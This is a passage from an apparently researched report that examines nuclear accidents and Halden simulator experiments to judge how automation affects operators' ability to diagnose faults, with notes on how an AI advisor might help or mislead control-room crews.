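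The accident at Unit 2 supports Bainbridge's point that companies train operators to follow instructions and then depend on them to recognise when an instruction does not fit. It gives little support to her claim that skill fades with disuse, because the unit had entered commercial service only three months before the accident and its operators had not spent years watching it run itself. They also did not trust the automation too much, since they overrode it when it was right.

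About five and a half minutes into the accident, an AI advisor would have had good data showing that the coolant had reached its boiling point. Water's boiling point depends on its pressure, and the control room had readings of both temperature and pressure. Comparing them takes only simple arithmetic, and the NRC later required plants to display the margin to boiling. But an advisor that accepted the valve light as proof that the valve had closed would have started from the same mistake as the crew.

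The data also became harder to use as the accident went on. The plant computer printed question marks whenever the thermometers above the core read more than 700°F (371°C). Technicians measured some of them directly and found temperatures above 2,000°F (about 1,100°C), but supervisors did not believe the readings.

### H. B. Robinson, 2010

By 2010 American crews had plant-specific simulators, symptom-based procedures and a technical advisor on every shift. On 28 March that year H. B. Robinson, a pressurised water reactor in South Carolina, was at full power when an electrical cable failed and caught fire. A breaker should have isolated the fault in 0.9 seconds, but it had no control power and stayed closed. Staff had noticed in November 2008 that the breaker's indicator light was out, and had changed the bulb twice without fixing the problem.

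The timeline comes from the NRC's *H. B. Robinson Steam Electric Plant* (2010), the report of the team that inspected the plant afterwards.

| Time | Plant and automatic equipment | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 18:52 | The fault slows a main coolant pump and the reactor trips. Part of the plant loses power | Begins the emergency procedures |
| 18:58 | Pressuriser level falls below the range of the gauge | Does not recognise how fast the reactor is cooling |
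| 19:00 | Safety injection starts on low pressure. An automatic change of water supply fails | Regards the injection as normal |
| 19:25 | A brief loss of instrument power closes the main steam valves, which ends the cooling | Has taken no action to stop the cooling |
| 19:31 | Cooling water returns to the pump seals | Finds a closed valve and reopens it after 39 minutes |
| 19:37 | The charging pumps lose their flow because their tank is empty | Notices the failed change of supply at 19:46 |
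| 22:34 | Power returns to damaged equipment and starts a second fire | Resets protective relays while a fault signal is still present |

The reactor cooled too quickly because the loss of power had opened drain valves that let steam flow to the condenser. The valves that would normally have shut off this path had no electricity. The cooling lowered the water level and pressure in the pressuriser, as it would after a steam pipe burst. The crew could have stopped this by closing the main steam valves from the control room, but their emergency procedures did not list that action for this situation, and the operators relied only on the actions listed there.

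Two of the operators told the inspectors that they had known safety injection was coming because one of the main coolant pumps had stopped. They had seen this in a simulator exercise, but there the reactor tripped from 50 per cent power. At full power, the loss of a pump makes safety injection less likely. The operators thought they understood what was happening and did not look for evidence that they were wrong.

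The simulator also misled the crew about a valve. The seals on the main coolant pumps can leak reactor water if they overheat, so two separate flows of water cool them. The valve on one flow closed when its power supply switched to a diesel generator. The simulator never showed this because its model of the valve ignored the power supply. The other flow came from the charging pumps, whose tank was running low. The pumps should have switched automatically to a larger tank, but technicians had wired an earlier modification incorrectly, which prevented the switch. The crew reopened the valve only six minutes before the charging flow failed.

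Few people were watching the panels. One operator spent about the first 30 minutes on the fire procedure, which left a supervisor and one operator to handle the emergency procedures. The shift manager and the technical advisor were busy working out how serious an emergency to declare. Later, the advisor noticed that an operator had lined up the charging pumps incorrectly, and the operator corrected the error.

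Robinson is strong evidence for two of Bainbridge's claims. The crew followed instructions when they needed to think beyond them, and they did not notice when automatic equipment failed. Robinson is also evidence against relying on simulators alone to solve the problem, because simulator training can also lead operators to expect the wrong thing. Eurasia Review's *Oversight At South Carolina Nuclear Plant Increased By NRC* reports that the regulator later issued findings over the training on pump seals and the use of procedures after the trip. Both were "white", the second-lowest of four grades.

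An AI advisor would have had better data here than at any of the other plants. The falling pressuriser level and the reactor temperature were available before safety injection started, but only a few minutes before. The low tank level was available for most of the 46 minutes in which nobody noticed it. Its best opportunity came after 21:26, when the crew moved to a procedure written for an undamaged plant. For the next 68 minutes, a lit alarm showed that the transformer fault signal was still present, and the crew had no need to hurry.

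The crew already had advice they did not use. The response sheet for the low tank alarm had instructions to change the water supply by hand, but they did not open it. Engineers in another room could have assessed the electrical damage, but the shift manager did not ask them. An AI advisor might have helped by giving advice unprompted. But if its developers had trained it on the plant's simulator, it could have learned the same wrong behaviour for the valve.

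### Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1, 2011

According to the *Interim Report* of the Investigation Committee, a Japanese government inquiry, the earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March 2011 and the tsunami arrived at about 15:35. The reactor tripped during the earthquake, and at 14:52 high pressure automatically started the isolation condenser. In this system, steam from the reactor rises into tubes inside a tank of water, condenses and runs back by gravity. The condenser can remove decay heat without alternating current, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

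At 15:03 the crew stopped the isolation condenser because the reactor was cooling faster than the rules allowed, and then ran part of it by hand, on and off. Manual control worked. *Analysis of isolation condenser behavior at Unit 1 of Fukushima Daiichi NPS*, a study by a Japanese safety organisation, found that the reactor's water level stayed almost normal for the 50 minutes before the tsunami.

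The flood then cut off both alternating current and battery power. The lights on the control panel went out, so the crew could not see whether the condenser's valves were open. As a safety feature, the circuit that detects a broken condenser pipe was designed to close the valves if it lost power. The Science Council of Japan (2017) concluded that the loss of power left the valves almost fully closed and that the condenser did not work from then on.

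This was a systemic automation failure, in which the automation works as built but misleads, hides a fault or acts outside the conditions it was designed for. Closing the valves makes sense if a pipe has burst, but here the pipes were intact, and the circuit shut down the only cooling that could have run without power.

The crew could not determine whether the condenser was running. Shortly before 17:00, people outside saw a little steam at its vents, which suggested that it was. A condenser working at full capacity makes a loud noise and a lot of steam, but the operators appear never to have run it in a real event before that afternoon. The plant's emergency headquarters continued to believe it was working. CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, notes that only Unit 1 had such a condenser, so experience on the other reactors would not have helped.

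Some battery power returned at 18:18, and the lights showed that the valves were closed. The operators opened them and saw steam. At 18:25 the steam stopped, and they closed one valve again. TEPCO, the plant's owner, maintains that its staff followed the operating manual and overlooked nothing. It argues that the condenser made no difference by then, because it calculates that the water had fallen to the top of the fuel at 17:46.

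That defence covers only what the crew did after 18:18, not what would have happened if they had realised at 15:40 that the valves were closed and found a way to open them. Yamamoto, Narabayashi and colleagues calculated in *Research on passive cooling system with isolation condenser* that the condenser could have removed the decay heat under some conditions. But without power, the crew would have had to work inside the reactor building to open the valves, so realising they were closed would not have been enough.

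NAIIC (2012), the commission appointed by Japan's parliament, placed more of the responsibility on the company. It found that the response could have been more effective with better knowledge of severe accidents, better training for them, and earlier instructions to the staff on site.

Of the accidents described here, this one best fits Bainbridge's claim that people do not acquire working knowledge of equipment they never use. It also supports her argument that automatic equipment should fail obviously. But the loss of power caused most of the damage, and a crew that knew the condenser well might still have failed to save the reactor.

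An AI advisor in the control room would have lost its data, and probably its own power, at about 15:37. The water level gauge gave useful readings again from 16:42 to 16:56, showing that the level was falling. Even without readings, an advisor with its own battery and the plant's wiring diagrams could have told the crew, if asked, how the condenser valves were designed to behave when the plant's batteries failed. The crew needed that information within minutes of the flood.

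Later readings could have misled both the advisor and the crew. The Investigation Committee's *The Damage and Accident Responses at the Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS* explains that the gauge compares the water pressure in two pipes. One connects to the lower part of the reactor, and the other, the reference leg, should stay full to a fixed height. The pressure in the first pipe is 78.53 kilopascals lower than in the reference leg when the reactor's water is three metres below the top of the fuel, and 1.06 kilopascals lower when the water is five metres above it. Each metre of water therefore changes the difference by about 9.7 kilopascals.

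The gauge measured the water level by the difference in pressure between the reactor water and a reference leg, a pipe meant to stay full of water. If heat boils a metre of water out of the reference leg, the difference shrinks and the gauge reads about a metre too high. At 21:19 the gauge put the water 200 millimetres above the fuel, although by TEPCO's analysis the fuel had begun to uncover three and a half hours earlier. Software would have had no basis for rejecting that reading unless it also modelled how the gauge could fail. Some pressure gauges in the reactor building needed no electricity, but a person had to go there to read them, and radiation was making that dangerous.

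### Browns Ferry, 1975

On 22 March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the seal around some cables. The fire spread through the cables that controlled two boiling water reactors. Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, reports that the fire disabled all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems and most of Unit 2's. Nuclear Engineering International reports that lights on the control panel were giving incorrect indications, which made it hard for the operators to tell what still worked.

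An operator shut down Unit 1 by hand at 12:51. From 12:55 the reactor lost its normal feedwater and its emergency cooling. CCNR, a Canadian campaign group, quotes the operator's account that only the control rod drive pump, a small pump normally used to help move the control rods, was still supplying water. The operator turned its flow up to maximum, but it could not replace all the water boiling away.

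Other pumps were still running, including the condensate booster pumps, which normally help return water from the turbine to the reactor, but they could not push water into a reactor at high pressure. According to the NRC, the operators opened relief valves at 13:20 to lower the pressure until the booster pumps could supply water. The water level had fallen from about 16 feet (five metres) above the fuel to about four feet (just over one metre), but the fuel stayed covered.

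At 18:00 the relief valves failed closed. The pressure rose again, and for almost four hours only the control rod drive pumps supplied water to the reactor. The crew regained control of the valves at 21:50 and established normal shutdown cooling at 9:10 the next morning. Decay heat had fallen considerably by the evening, which helps explain why these small pumps were enough the second time.

No automatic system could have done this, because the designers had not expected one fire to disable so many systems and had provided no automatic sequence for using the booster pumps this way. The operators had to know which pumps still had power and what pressure each could overcome. They also had to see that releasing steam, which loses water at first, would let them add more water later. This is what Bainbridge meant by inventing a response from an understanding of the process. Unit 1 had been in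 commercial service for less than eight months, so the crew had probably used this equipment during recent start-ups.

An advisor reading the damaged circuits would have received false signals, and a confident diagnosis based on them could have been worse than none. The advisor could still have helped with a narrower question that depended on design data, such as which working pumps could supply water and at what pressure.

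Fukushima Daini, about 10 kilometres from Daiichi, shows what operators can do when their instruments survive. INPO, the American nuclear industry's safety institute, reports that the plant's four reactors were also at full power and that nobody was prepared for so large a tsunami (INPO, 2012). But the plant kept one outside power line and its control room readings. Workers laid about nine kilometres of heavy cable by hand to restore cooling pumps, and changed the order of the work when pressure began rising faster in one reactor than in another. All four reactors reached a safe shutdown without core damage. An AI advisor could have helped by forecasting which reactor would reach its limits first, but workers would still have had to lay the cable.

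### How much of this automation caused

All of these events involved automation, but they also involved bad instruments, poor training and weak design. The table separates these factors for the four main cases.

| Event | Automation | Instruments | Training and procedures | Design and maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Started injection correctly | Valve light showed the signal, not the position | Taught operators to avoid a full pressuriser | No gauge for the water level in the reactor vessel |
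| Robinson | Failed to change the water supply | Mostly sound | Taught operators to expect safety injection | Unsuitable cable, and a breaker without control power |
| Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1 | Closed the condenser valves when power failed | Lost, then false | Little or no experience of running the condenser | Power supplies exposed to flooding |
| Browns Ferry | Emergency systems failed when cables burned | Some false indications | Operators knew enough to improvise | Cables for separate safety systems close together |

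None of these investigations shows that operators lost the ability to diagnose the fault because automation did the work. As with the Marshall pipeline, investigators had no long record of the same people's performance. The closest is from Robinson, where the NRC reviewed six simulator evaluations of crews from 2008 to 2010 and found that four included comments about weak monitoring or control of the plant. In one, a crew had not noticed that steam valves were open, which is similar to what happened in 2010. The problem therefore existed before the fire, but two years of records are not enough to show whether it was getting worse.

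The accidents support the weaker claim that automation leaves operators with situations they have rarely or never handled. At Daiichi, the operators were unfamiliar with the equipment. At Robinson, they knew the equipment but had never practised so many failures at once, and the inspectors found that no recent simulator exercise had been as complex as the real event.

Engineers have also drawn the opposite lesson from plant upsets. Quinn, Bockhorst and colleagues (2012), in a report for Idaho National Laboratory, proposed automating more of the control systems so that plants would depend less on operators when time is short. More automation helps only in upsets that designers can foresee. It would have helped at Robinson, where the crew had about eight minutes between the trip and safety injection and an automatic signal could have closed the main steam valves, but not at Browns Ferry, where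 the fire disabled the automatic systems.

### What case reports leave out

Crew errors are one reason investigators study some events much more closely than others. The NRC sent a small team to Robinson on 30 March 2010, then a larger one on 19 April after learning of several operating errors and the threat to the pump seals. It estimated the chance that such an event would lead to core damage at 4.2 in 100,000. If the same cable had burned but an alert crew had closed the steam valves in two minutes, the public record would probably be much shorter.

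Robinson was one of several events that drew extra attention that year. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) describes 14 special inspections that the NRC reported on in 2010, prompted by troubling events, equipment problems and security shortcomings. The group found that owners, and often the NRC itself, had tolerated known safety problems. None of this shows how often crews handle faults well, because nobody sends inspection teams to study shifts that go smoothly.

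Accident investigations rarely cover similar failures that ended safely, but the Kemeny commission's investigation of Three Mile Island did. It found that relief valves of the type that stuck open there had failed at least 11 times before at plants from the same manufacturer, and that nine of them had stuck open. None of those failures destroyed a core. In one of them, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, the operators cut back the injection of cooling water too early, as the Three Mile Island crew later did, but they found the open valve after about 20 minutes and closed it. That reactor was at only 9 per cent power, so it had much less decay heat and its crew had more time. The case shows that almost the same mistake need not end in an accident, but it can't show how often operators intervene successfully.

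Hindsight is hard to correct for. An investigator who knows that the relief valve was open can pick out the hot pipe as an obvious clue, but the operators saw that reading among more than a hundred alarms and had an innocent explanation for it. People interviewed after learning what went wrong may also remember their earlier beliefs as clearer than they were. Interviews are therefore weaker evidence of what operators believed than equipment records are of when a valve closed.

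Official conclusions also change. Early investigators of Three Mile Island did not realise how badly the core had melted. Years later, engineers examined the inside of the vessel and found that about half of the core had melted. In Japan, the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014) re-examined the operating status of the isolation condenser, one of the questions the parliamentary commission had left open.

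The NRC's *Preliminary Special Study Report on Human Performance in Operating Events* (1992) used on-site evaluations of 17 events to look for patterns that might apply to other plants. Comparing many events reduces the risk of basing a theory on a single dramatic one, but the sample still included no ordinary shifts for comparison.

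## Simulator experiments on highly automated operation

Simulator experiments can test how the same crew would perform with less automation, which accident investigators can rarely determine. Most of these experiments test the lumberjack model, which predicts that more automation improves routine performance but worsens performance after the automation fails. Evidence for the model comes mainly from students doing fairly simple tasks. Experiments on nuclear simulators have not found the predicted decline after a failure, but researchers disagree about whether the automation in the most important of them ever failed.

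### The lumberjack model and its evidence

The lumberjack effect is named after the idea that taller trees fall harder when they are cut down. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020; DOA stands for "degree of automation"), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues give the example of navigation software for surgeons. While the software works, surgeons with a more automated version should be faster and more accurate, with less effort. When it fails, they should do worse than surgeons whose software was less automated. According to the model, this is because people with less to do pay less attention to the task, so they have already lost some situation awareness when the failure occurs.

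To compare very different systems, researchers divide a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system ranks as more automated if automation does more of the work within a stage, or if it takes on later stages or more of them. The ranking shows which of two systems is more automated, but not by how much.

Wickens and colleagues base the model on a 2014 meta-analysis led by Onnasch, which statistically pooled 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. Because few experiments reported how large their effects were, Onnasch's team ranked the conditions within each experiment, treating two as tied unless they differed significantly, and calculated how closely that ranking followed the degree of automation. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is +1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the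 other.

| Outcome | Experiments that measured it | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

A failure here meant the automation broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand. In five of the nine experiments that tested this, they did worse after using more automation. Situation awareness fell in five experiments, stayed the same in four and rose in two. The correlations are based on ranks, so they measure how consistently results went in one direction, not how large the differences were. A correlation of −0.34 could go with a delay of two seconds or two minutes.

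The meta-analysis also looked separately at six experiments comparing automation that only analyses information with automation that also helps choose the action. In these experiments, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a failure dropped to −0.90. The proposed reason is that people who choose an action themselves understand and remember the situation better. This distinction matters for AI advisors because they can do either. An advisor that names a leaking valve only analyses information, but one that also proposes closing another valve helps choose the action. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, so the −0.90 is weak evidence for a firm rule.

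The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning examined the other four in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018). Two of these used military personnel, one on a task outside their expertise and the other on an imagined future task that overlapped only partly with their jobs. Of the remaining two, one used air traffic controllers and the other used airline pilots. Only the study of air traffic controllers measured what happened after the automation failed, and it found no significant effect. One military study had only six participants, and the other had only three for each level of automation.

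The model's most important prediction for a control room had therefore been tested with experts only once, and the result did not support it. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the model may work for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but they object to applying it to complex work. Wickens and colleagues also consider the shortage of real operators an obvious drawback of their meta-analysis, and say that little research with real operators existed when they did it.

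### Four older studies from Halden

Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, a researcher at the Halden laboratory, reanalysed four of the experiments that Halden ran between 1998 and 2009. They reported the results in a 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*.

In the 1998 study, two process experts and a nuclear engineer wrote six scenarios and classified each by how automated and how complex it was. They let the task vary with the automation, because in a real plant the amount of automation depends on the task. This made the scenarios realistic but the results hard to interpret, since a difference in results between two scenarios could come from the automation or from the task.

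Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the experts' classification from technical information about the scenarios. They devised formulas based on how often and for how long interlocks, controllers, limitations, protections and automatic sequences acted in each scenario. Some formulas also subtracted the work that people did by hand. The formulas gave conflicting results, and none matched the experts' classification. By choosing the right formula, they could have given a scenario almost any level of automation. They suggested that the level of automation may be an abstraction with no basis in real plants.

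The evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. This count gives more weight to a heater controller that runs for an hour than to a reactor trip that takes a second, so the formulas may have failed because they counted the wrong thing. But the study does show that nobody can determine a plant's degree of automation just by looking at its equipment. People in other industries have had similar trouble. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a US aviation working group which found that several airlines had adopted strict levels of automation for their pilots and then dropped them, because pilots use the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in many combinations. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found such levels useful, and nobody said yes.

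In the 2009 study, the automation did nearly everything, including taking a simulated plant from a cold start to 50 per cent power and carrying out basic monitoring, while the operators stepped in when systems failed. The operators had never used automation that controlled a whole plant. The experiment was mainly about displays, staffing and transparency (showing the operator what the automation is doing, why, and its limits), but the researchers also used it to look for operators who had fallen out of the loop.

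The researchers expected to find many events in which operators were out of the loop. A process expert watched each crew and pressed a button when it seemed to have lost track of the plant, and again when it recovered. The researchers combined these judgements with low scores for situation awareness and performance, video recordings, simulator logs and interviews. They found 17 probable out-of-the-loop events, against 127 observations in which the operators were in the loop. Experts then analysed the 17 events one by one. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected losses of performance were absent.

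The result is surprising, because unfamiliar automation that runs a whole plant should be close to the worst case for an operator. But the study had no comparison group with less automation, and its successive filters were designed to find extreme cases. It would not have detected a delay shared by all crews, such as each responding a minute later than it would have after starting up the plant by hand.

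The other two studies, both from 2002, varied how much a computerised procedure did for its user. Halden's researchers ran the first on a simulator belonging to EDF, the French electricity company. Judging by the reported statistics, six people each worked with three degrees of automation. Greater automation made routine work more efficient but had no detectable effect on workload, situation awareness or performance after a failure.

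In explaining the results, Jamieson and Skraaning write that the participants were mostly engineers rather than licensed operators, but a table later in the talk lists them as licensed operators. The first description is probably correct, because it is more specific and the pair's 2018 article includes only the other 2002 experiment in its list of studies with non-student participants. The participants worked alone instead of in crews and did not have to use the procedure system. With six participants, the experiment could have detected only a very large penalty.

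Another possible explanation fits the lumberjack model. The performance penalty when automation fails may stay roughly level until the degree of automation reaches a threshold, and rise only after that. The procedures at EDF may not have reached that threshold. But nobody knows where it is, so supporters of the model could use this explanation to dismiss any experiment that finds no penalty.

### The stuck valve experiment

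The second 2002 experiment is the most important because it tested licensed crews in a full-scope simulator at Halden. Jamieson and Skraaning published it in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) as a test of the lumberjack model. Eight crews of three used four versions of a computerised procedure, one manual and three with increasing automation.

Each scenario began with a routine test of the system that relieves pressure in the reactor. For about 30 minutes, the crew opened and closed 16 small pilot valves and checked that the relief valve connected to each one had closed. One pilot valve failed, which left its relief valve stuck open. The procedure software could not continue because the plant did not meet the conditions for the next step. The right response was to close the block valve, a second valve in the same line. The crew at Three Mile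 Island took more than two hours to find essentially the same fault, but the Halden crews were already checking whether each valve had closed.

A new disturbance then activated the relief system. It was an electrical failure in one scenario, a leak in two, and the loss of a condenser cooling pump in the fourth. If the crew had not closed the block valve, the reactor cooled quickly and lost water. Finally, the reactor tripped automatically, which opened the relief valves again and gave the crew another chance to deal with the one that stuck. Each crew went through the four scenarios, one with each version of the procedure, in random order.

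The researchers found no significant effect of automation on how quickly the crews responded, how well they handled the task, or their workload. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the model predicts. However, with more automation, the operators reported poorer cooperation with the system and more difficulties associated with being out of the loop.

The evidence that situation awareness rose is weaker than a summary of the results suggests. The overall comparison of the four versions was borderline (p = 0.05), although a test for a steady rise from one version to the next gave a clearer result (p = 0.01) and showed a large effect. The overall comparison was clearer for ratings of out-of-the-loop difficulty and clearest for ratings of cooperation.

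### Whether the automation failed

Wickens and colleagues made five criticisms of the experiment. The most serious is that it tested the wrong kind of failure. They argued that a proper test would make the procedure software unavailable, or have it recommend a wrong step or fail to report an important fact about the plant. In this experiment a valve failed, and the software was there to help with it. More help with finding and managing a fault should not make people worse at it, and might make them better.

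Jamieson and Skraaning later answered that this definition of failure is too narrow, as Cooke explains in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*. Automation depends on sensors, valves and other equipment, and in many accidents it worked as designed while something it depended on did not. Van Paassen (2024) supports this view, arguing that operators care about what the automation does for them and so regard any loss of its support as a failure of the automation. The crews at Halden did lose that support, because the software could not continue.

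The experiment is therefore a reasonable test of what happens when a plant fault stops the automation and the crew has to carry on. The stop also signals to the crew that something is wrong, which is close to Bainbridge's advice that automation should fail obviously. The experiment did not test whether crews notice when the software gives a wrong instruction and keeps going, so it is evidence about an AI advisor that stops giving advice, but not about one that is confidently wrong.

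In a table in their 2018 article, Jamieson and Skraaning listed the experiment's performance score under routine performance and left the column for performance after a failure empty. In their 2020 article, they counted the same score as performance after a failure. This inconsistency is another reason to be cautious about treating the score as a direct test of what happens when automation fails.

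A related criticism is that the experiment had no separate measure of routine performance. The lumberjack model predicts a trade-off between routine work and handling failures, and an experiment that measures only one of these cannot show whether the trade-off occurred. This matters less for whether operators can intervene, because if automation made crews worse at handling faults, that would be a safety problem whether or not it also made their routine work faster.

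### What the crews knew and what they felt

The measure of situation awareness also drew criticism. After each scenario, operators rated the importance of eight plant readings on a scale from one to six, and the researchers scored whether their ratings agreed with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues objected that an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. An operator with good general knowledge of the plant could also do well on the questionnaire after losing track of events. Researchers usually measure situation awareness by freezing the simulator, blanking the screens and asking operators for current values.

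Halden's researchers had avoided freezing the simulator because it interrupts the work, and developed the questionnaire as a cheaper substitute for tracking where operators look. They argued that no measure of situation awareness has been validated well enough in process control, and that a questionnaire at the end was fair because the stuck valve caused trouble throughout the scenario. Their reply to the critics, Jamieson and Skraaning's *The Harder They Fall* (2020), added that the meta-analysis had accepted indirect measures too, such as treating following wrong advice as a sign of lost awareness.

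The rise in questionnaire scores shows that crews with more automation came to agree more with the experts about what was important. It does not show that they understood the plant sooner, because a crew that was confused for the first 20 minutes may still have worked out which readings mattered by the end of the scenario.

Wickens and colleagues also thought that the operators' own ratings deserved more weight, since the rating questions came closest to what the model is about. The experimenters answered that the model does not predict how people feel, and that poor ratings may reflect unfamiliar software or a dislike of automation. Both are possible, but one would also expect poor ratings if automation caused a difficulty that the crews overcame, or one that the performance scores were too few to detect. The published figures imply about 22 complete sets of individual ratings, whereas each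 crew produced only one performance score per scenario.

### What eight crews can show

The fifth criticism concerned statistical power, the chance that an experiment will detect an effect that exists. With eight crews, a comparison between two versions of the procedure has an 80 per cent chance of reaching significance only if the average difference between them is about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the differences, which measures how much they vary from crew to crew. If the average is half a standard deviation, which many psychologists would call a medium effect, the chance is about one in four. An experiment with eight crews would therefore usually find no significant penalty even if there were a medium one.

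*The Harder They Fall* accepted that statistical power may have been low for response time and performance. It rejected calculating power from the results afterwards, which many statisticians also consider unsound, and instead added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. This raised the power to 0.94, but the effects of automation on response time and performance were still far from significant (p = 0.78 and p = 0.70).

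This is the strongest part of their reply, and it makes a large penalty unlikely in scenarios of this kind. But power is calculated for an effect of a chosen size, and an experiment with a power of 0.94 to detect a large delay may have little power to detect a small one. The crew at Robinson had only about eight minutes before safety injection started, so a delay of two minutes could have mattered. The most useful figure would be the longest delay consistent with the data, because designers could compare it with the time a crew has in a real accident.

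The two sides also disagree about what the lumberjack model claims. Jamieson and Skraaning treat it as predicting an effect wherever researchers vary the degree of automation, so repeated failures to find the effect count heavily against it. Its defenders treat the effect as a tendency that depends on the task, the display, the training and what else people have to do. On that reading, one null result is only weak evidence against the model. But the model is also less useful to designers, who need to know whether it applies to a control room before they build one.

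Another limit, common to nearly all experiments in this field, is that the crews could expect failures. Every crew met a stuck relief valve in all four scenarios, and people usually detect a second failure more easily than the first. The experimenters point out that the crews did not simply learn the answer, since some never found the block valve and others used it late or failed to use it again in the next scenario. That is good evidence that the task stayed hard, but Bainbridge was concerned about people who don't expect a failure because they have seen equipment work well for months or years.

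Wickens and colleagues concluded that it is still an open question whether the model applies to complex work, which is the fairest reading of the evidence. The Halden results are a good reason not to assume that more automated procedures make licensed crews much worse at handling plant faults, but they give little reason to expect crews to cope well when the automation itself misleads them.

### Failures in which the automation works as built

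The argument about the valve led Skraaning and Jamieson to study what counts as an automation failure. They published a classification in 2023, and *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) sets it out in full. One of their main examples was the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automatic system did what its designers intended but became uncontrollable when it received unreliable data. All the examples in the table come from real accidents except the one for interaction breakdown, which is invented.

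| Kind of failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary | The automation loses power, breaks or contains an error | A wiring error at Robinson stopped the charging pumps from switching to a larger tank |
| Systemic | The automation works as built but misleads, hides a fault or acts outside the conditions it was designed for | The condenser valves at Fukushima Daiichi closed when their control circuit lost power |
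| Interaction breakdown | The design hides what the automation is doing, misleads operators or blocks an action they need | A procedure screen changes to another mode without showing it |
| Human or organisational slip | People set the automation up wrongly or misunderstand it, often because of poor training or heavy workload | Officers on a cruise ship left unsuitable steering settings for the next watch |

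Researchers have rarely studied systemic failures, which have a cause that participants could discover. In most experiments, the automation stops or gives a wrong answer at random, so participants have no pattern to learn. Real operators can often learn when their equipment is likely to be unreliable, for instance in bad weather or during maintenance. A review of 164 studies of driving automation found only two that used a systemic failure.

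The categories can overlap when an AI advisor fails. If an advisor names the wrong valve, the inaccurate output is an elementary failure, and the misleading support it gives the crew is an interaction breakdown. The classification sorts failures by mechanism rather than by what operators see. Nobody has yet shown that people respond differently to each kind, and the later Halden experiments are partly meant to test this.

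Cooke wanted to study how a whole system of people and machines responds to a failure. Her most relevant example is an experiment in which three-member teams controlled a simulated drone to photograph targets. A person secretly played an intelligent software teammate and made deliberate mistakes, such as misunderstanding a request. In other cases, part of a display failed, and the human members passed the missing information to each other. When the supposed AI failed, they could succeed only by repeating their request, and many gave up without getting the photograph. Some thought the fault must be their own, because the AI ought to know the task better than they did. These people were new to the task, and licensed operators may be more confident, but the experiment suggests that people may find it harder to work around a failing AI teammate than a broken display.

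### How automation can hide a leak

Skraaning describes the kind of nuclear plant scenario that Halden's researchers have in mind. The automation keeps working toward its targets without detecting that equipment has failed, and so hides the failure. Automatic systems work against each other, and none detects when it has reached its limits. A hypothetical example of a small leak, with invented numbers, illustrates how most of this could happen.

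Suppose pumps draw water from a storage tank and add five litres a second to the reactor's cooling circuit, while another pipe returns five litres a second to the tank. An automatic controller adjusts the inflow to keep the water level in the pressuriser constant. A leak then lets out two litres a second, and the level starts to fall. The controller raises the inflow to seven litres a second and the level returns to normal, so an operator who looks at the level sees no sign of the leak.

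The storage tank now receives five litres a second and loses seven. If it holds 14,400 litres above its automatic refill point, it reaches that point after two hours. The refill system then returns its level to normal as well. Both systems have worked correctly, and as a result the two readings the crew is most likely to check no longer show the fault.

Now suppose the pumps can supply at most eight litres a second and the leak slowly grows. When it passes three litres a second, the controller can no longer compensate and the level begins to fall. This looks like a new fault to the crew, although the leak may be many hours old. They also have fewer ways to respond, because the pumps are already running at their limit.

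The difference between the two flows was evidence of the leak all along. If the level and temperature are steady, water that enters the circuit and does not leave through the outlet pipe must be escaping somewhere else. Real plants have other ways to find a leak, such as instruments that detect water collecting in the containment building. An AI advisor could compare the flows continuously, which people find tedious. But an advisor that relied mainly on levels and pressures would make the same mistake as the crew, and if it reported that conditions were normal, the crew would have less reason to look further.

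### The small reactor experiments

Halden began to test such failures with a simulator of a small modular reactor. Reactors of this type would be built largely in factories and may run with more automation and fewer staff. In the set-up Skraaning described in October 2024, operators work alone at a compact version of the laboratory's simulator, with a single reactor and the software's own display and automation. The researchers planned to find out whether systemic failures harm performance and safety, and then to test ways of helping operators deal with them.

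The Institute for Energy Technology (IFE), which runs the Halden laboratory, has scheduled related work for its meetings. The September 2023 programme included results from a study run in phases in the new simulator over 2022 and 2023 (IFE, 2023). The May 2025 programme included a talk on displays for supervising several reactors in the small-reactor simulator and another on procedures whose degree of automation can change during the work (IFE, 2024). For October 2026, IFE (2025) listed "Making Sense of Automation", a talk by Skraaning and colleagues, and another talk on errors in running several small reactors at once.

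The results of the systemic failure experiments are not public. This is not unusual for Halden, whose second procedure experiment took 18 years to appear in a journal. According to the NEA, the project issued 72 reports of its own between 2021 and 2023, compared with 23 journal articles and book chapters.

Testing operators one at a time helps with the problem of small samples, because researchers don't have to assemble whole crews. It also removes the colleague who might notice a mistake, as the technical advisor did at Robinson. If these operators miss a fault that the automation is hiding, researchers will still need to test whether a full crew would miss it.

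## Measurements and experiments on alarm floods

When automation hides a fault, the crew may not learn of it until a reading crosses an alarm limit. Bainbridge wanted alarms to alert operators to faults because people cannot watch a display that rarely changes for long. In a serious upset, however, so many alarms sound at once that the crew may be unable to identify the ones that matter. Engineers have been trying to reduce the number of alarms since the 1980s, and some now propose using AI to do it.

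### How one fault sets off so many alarms

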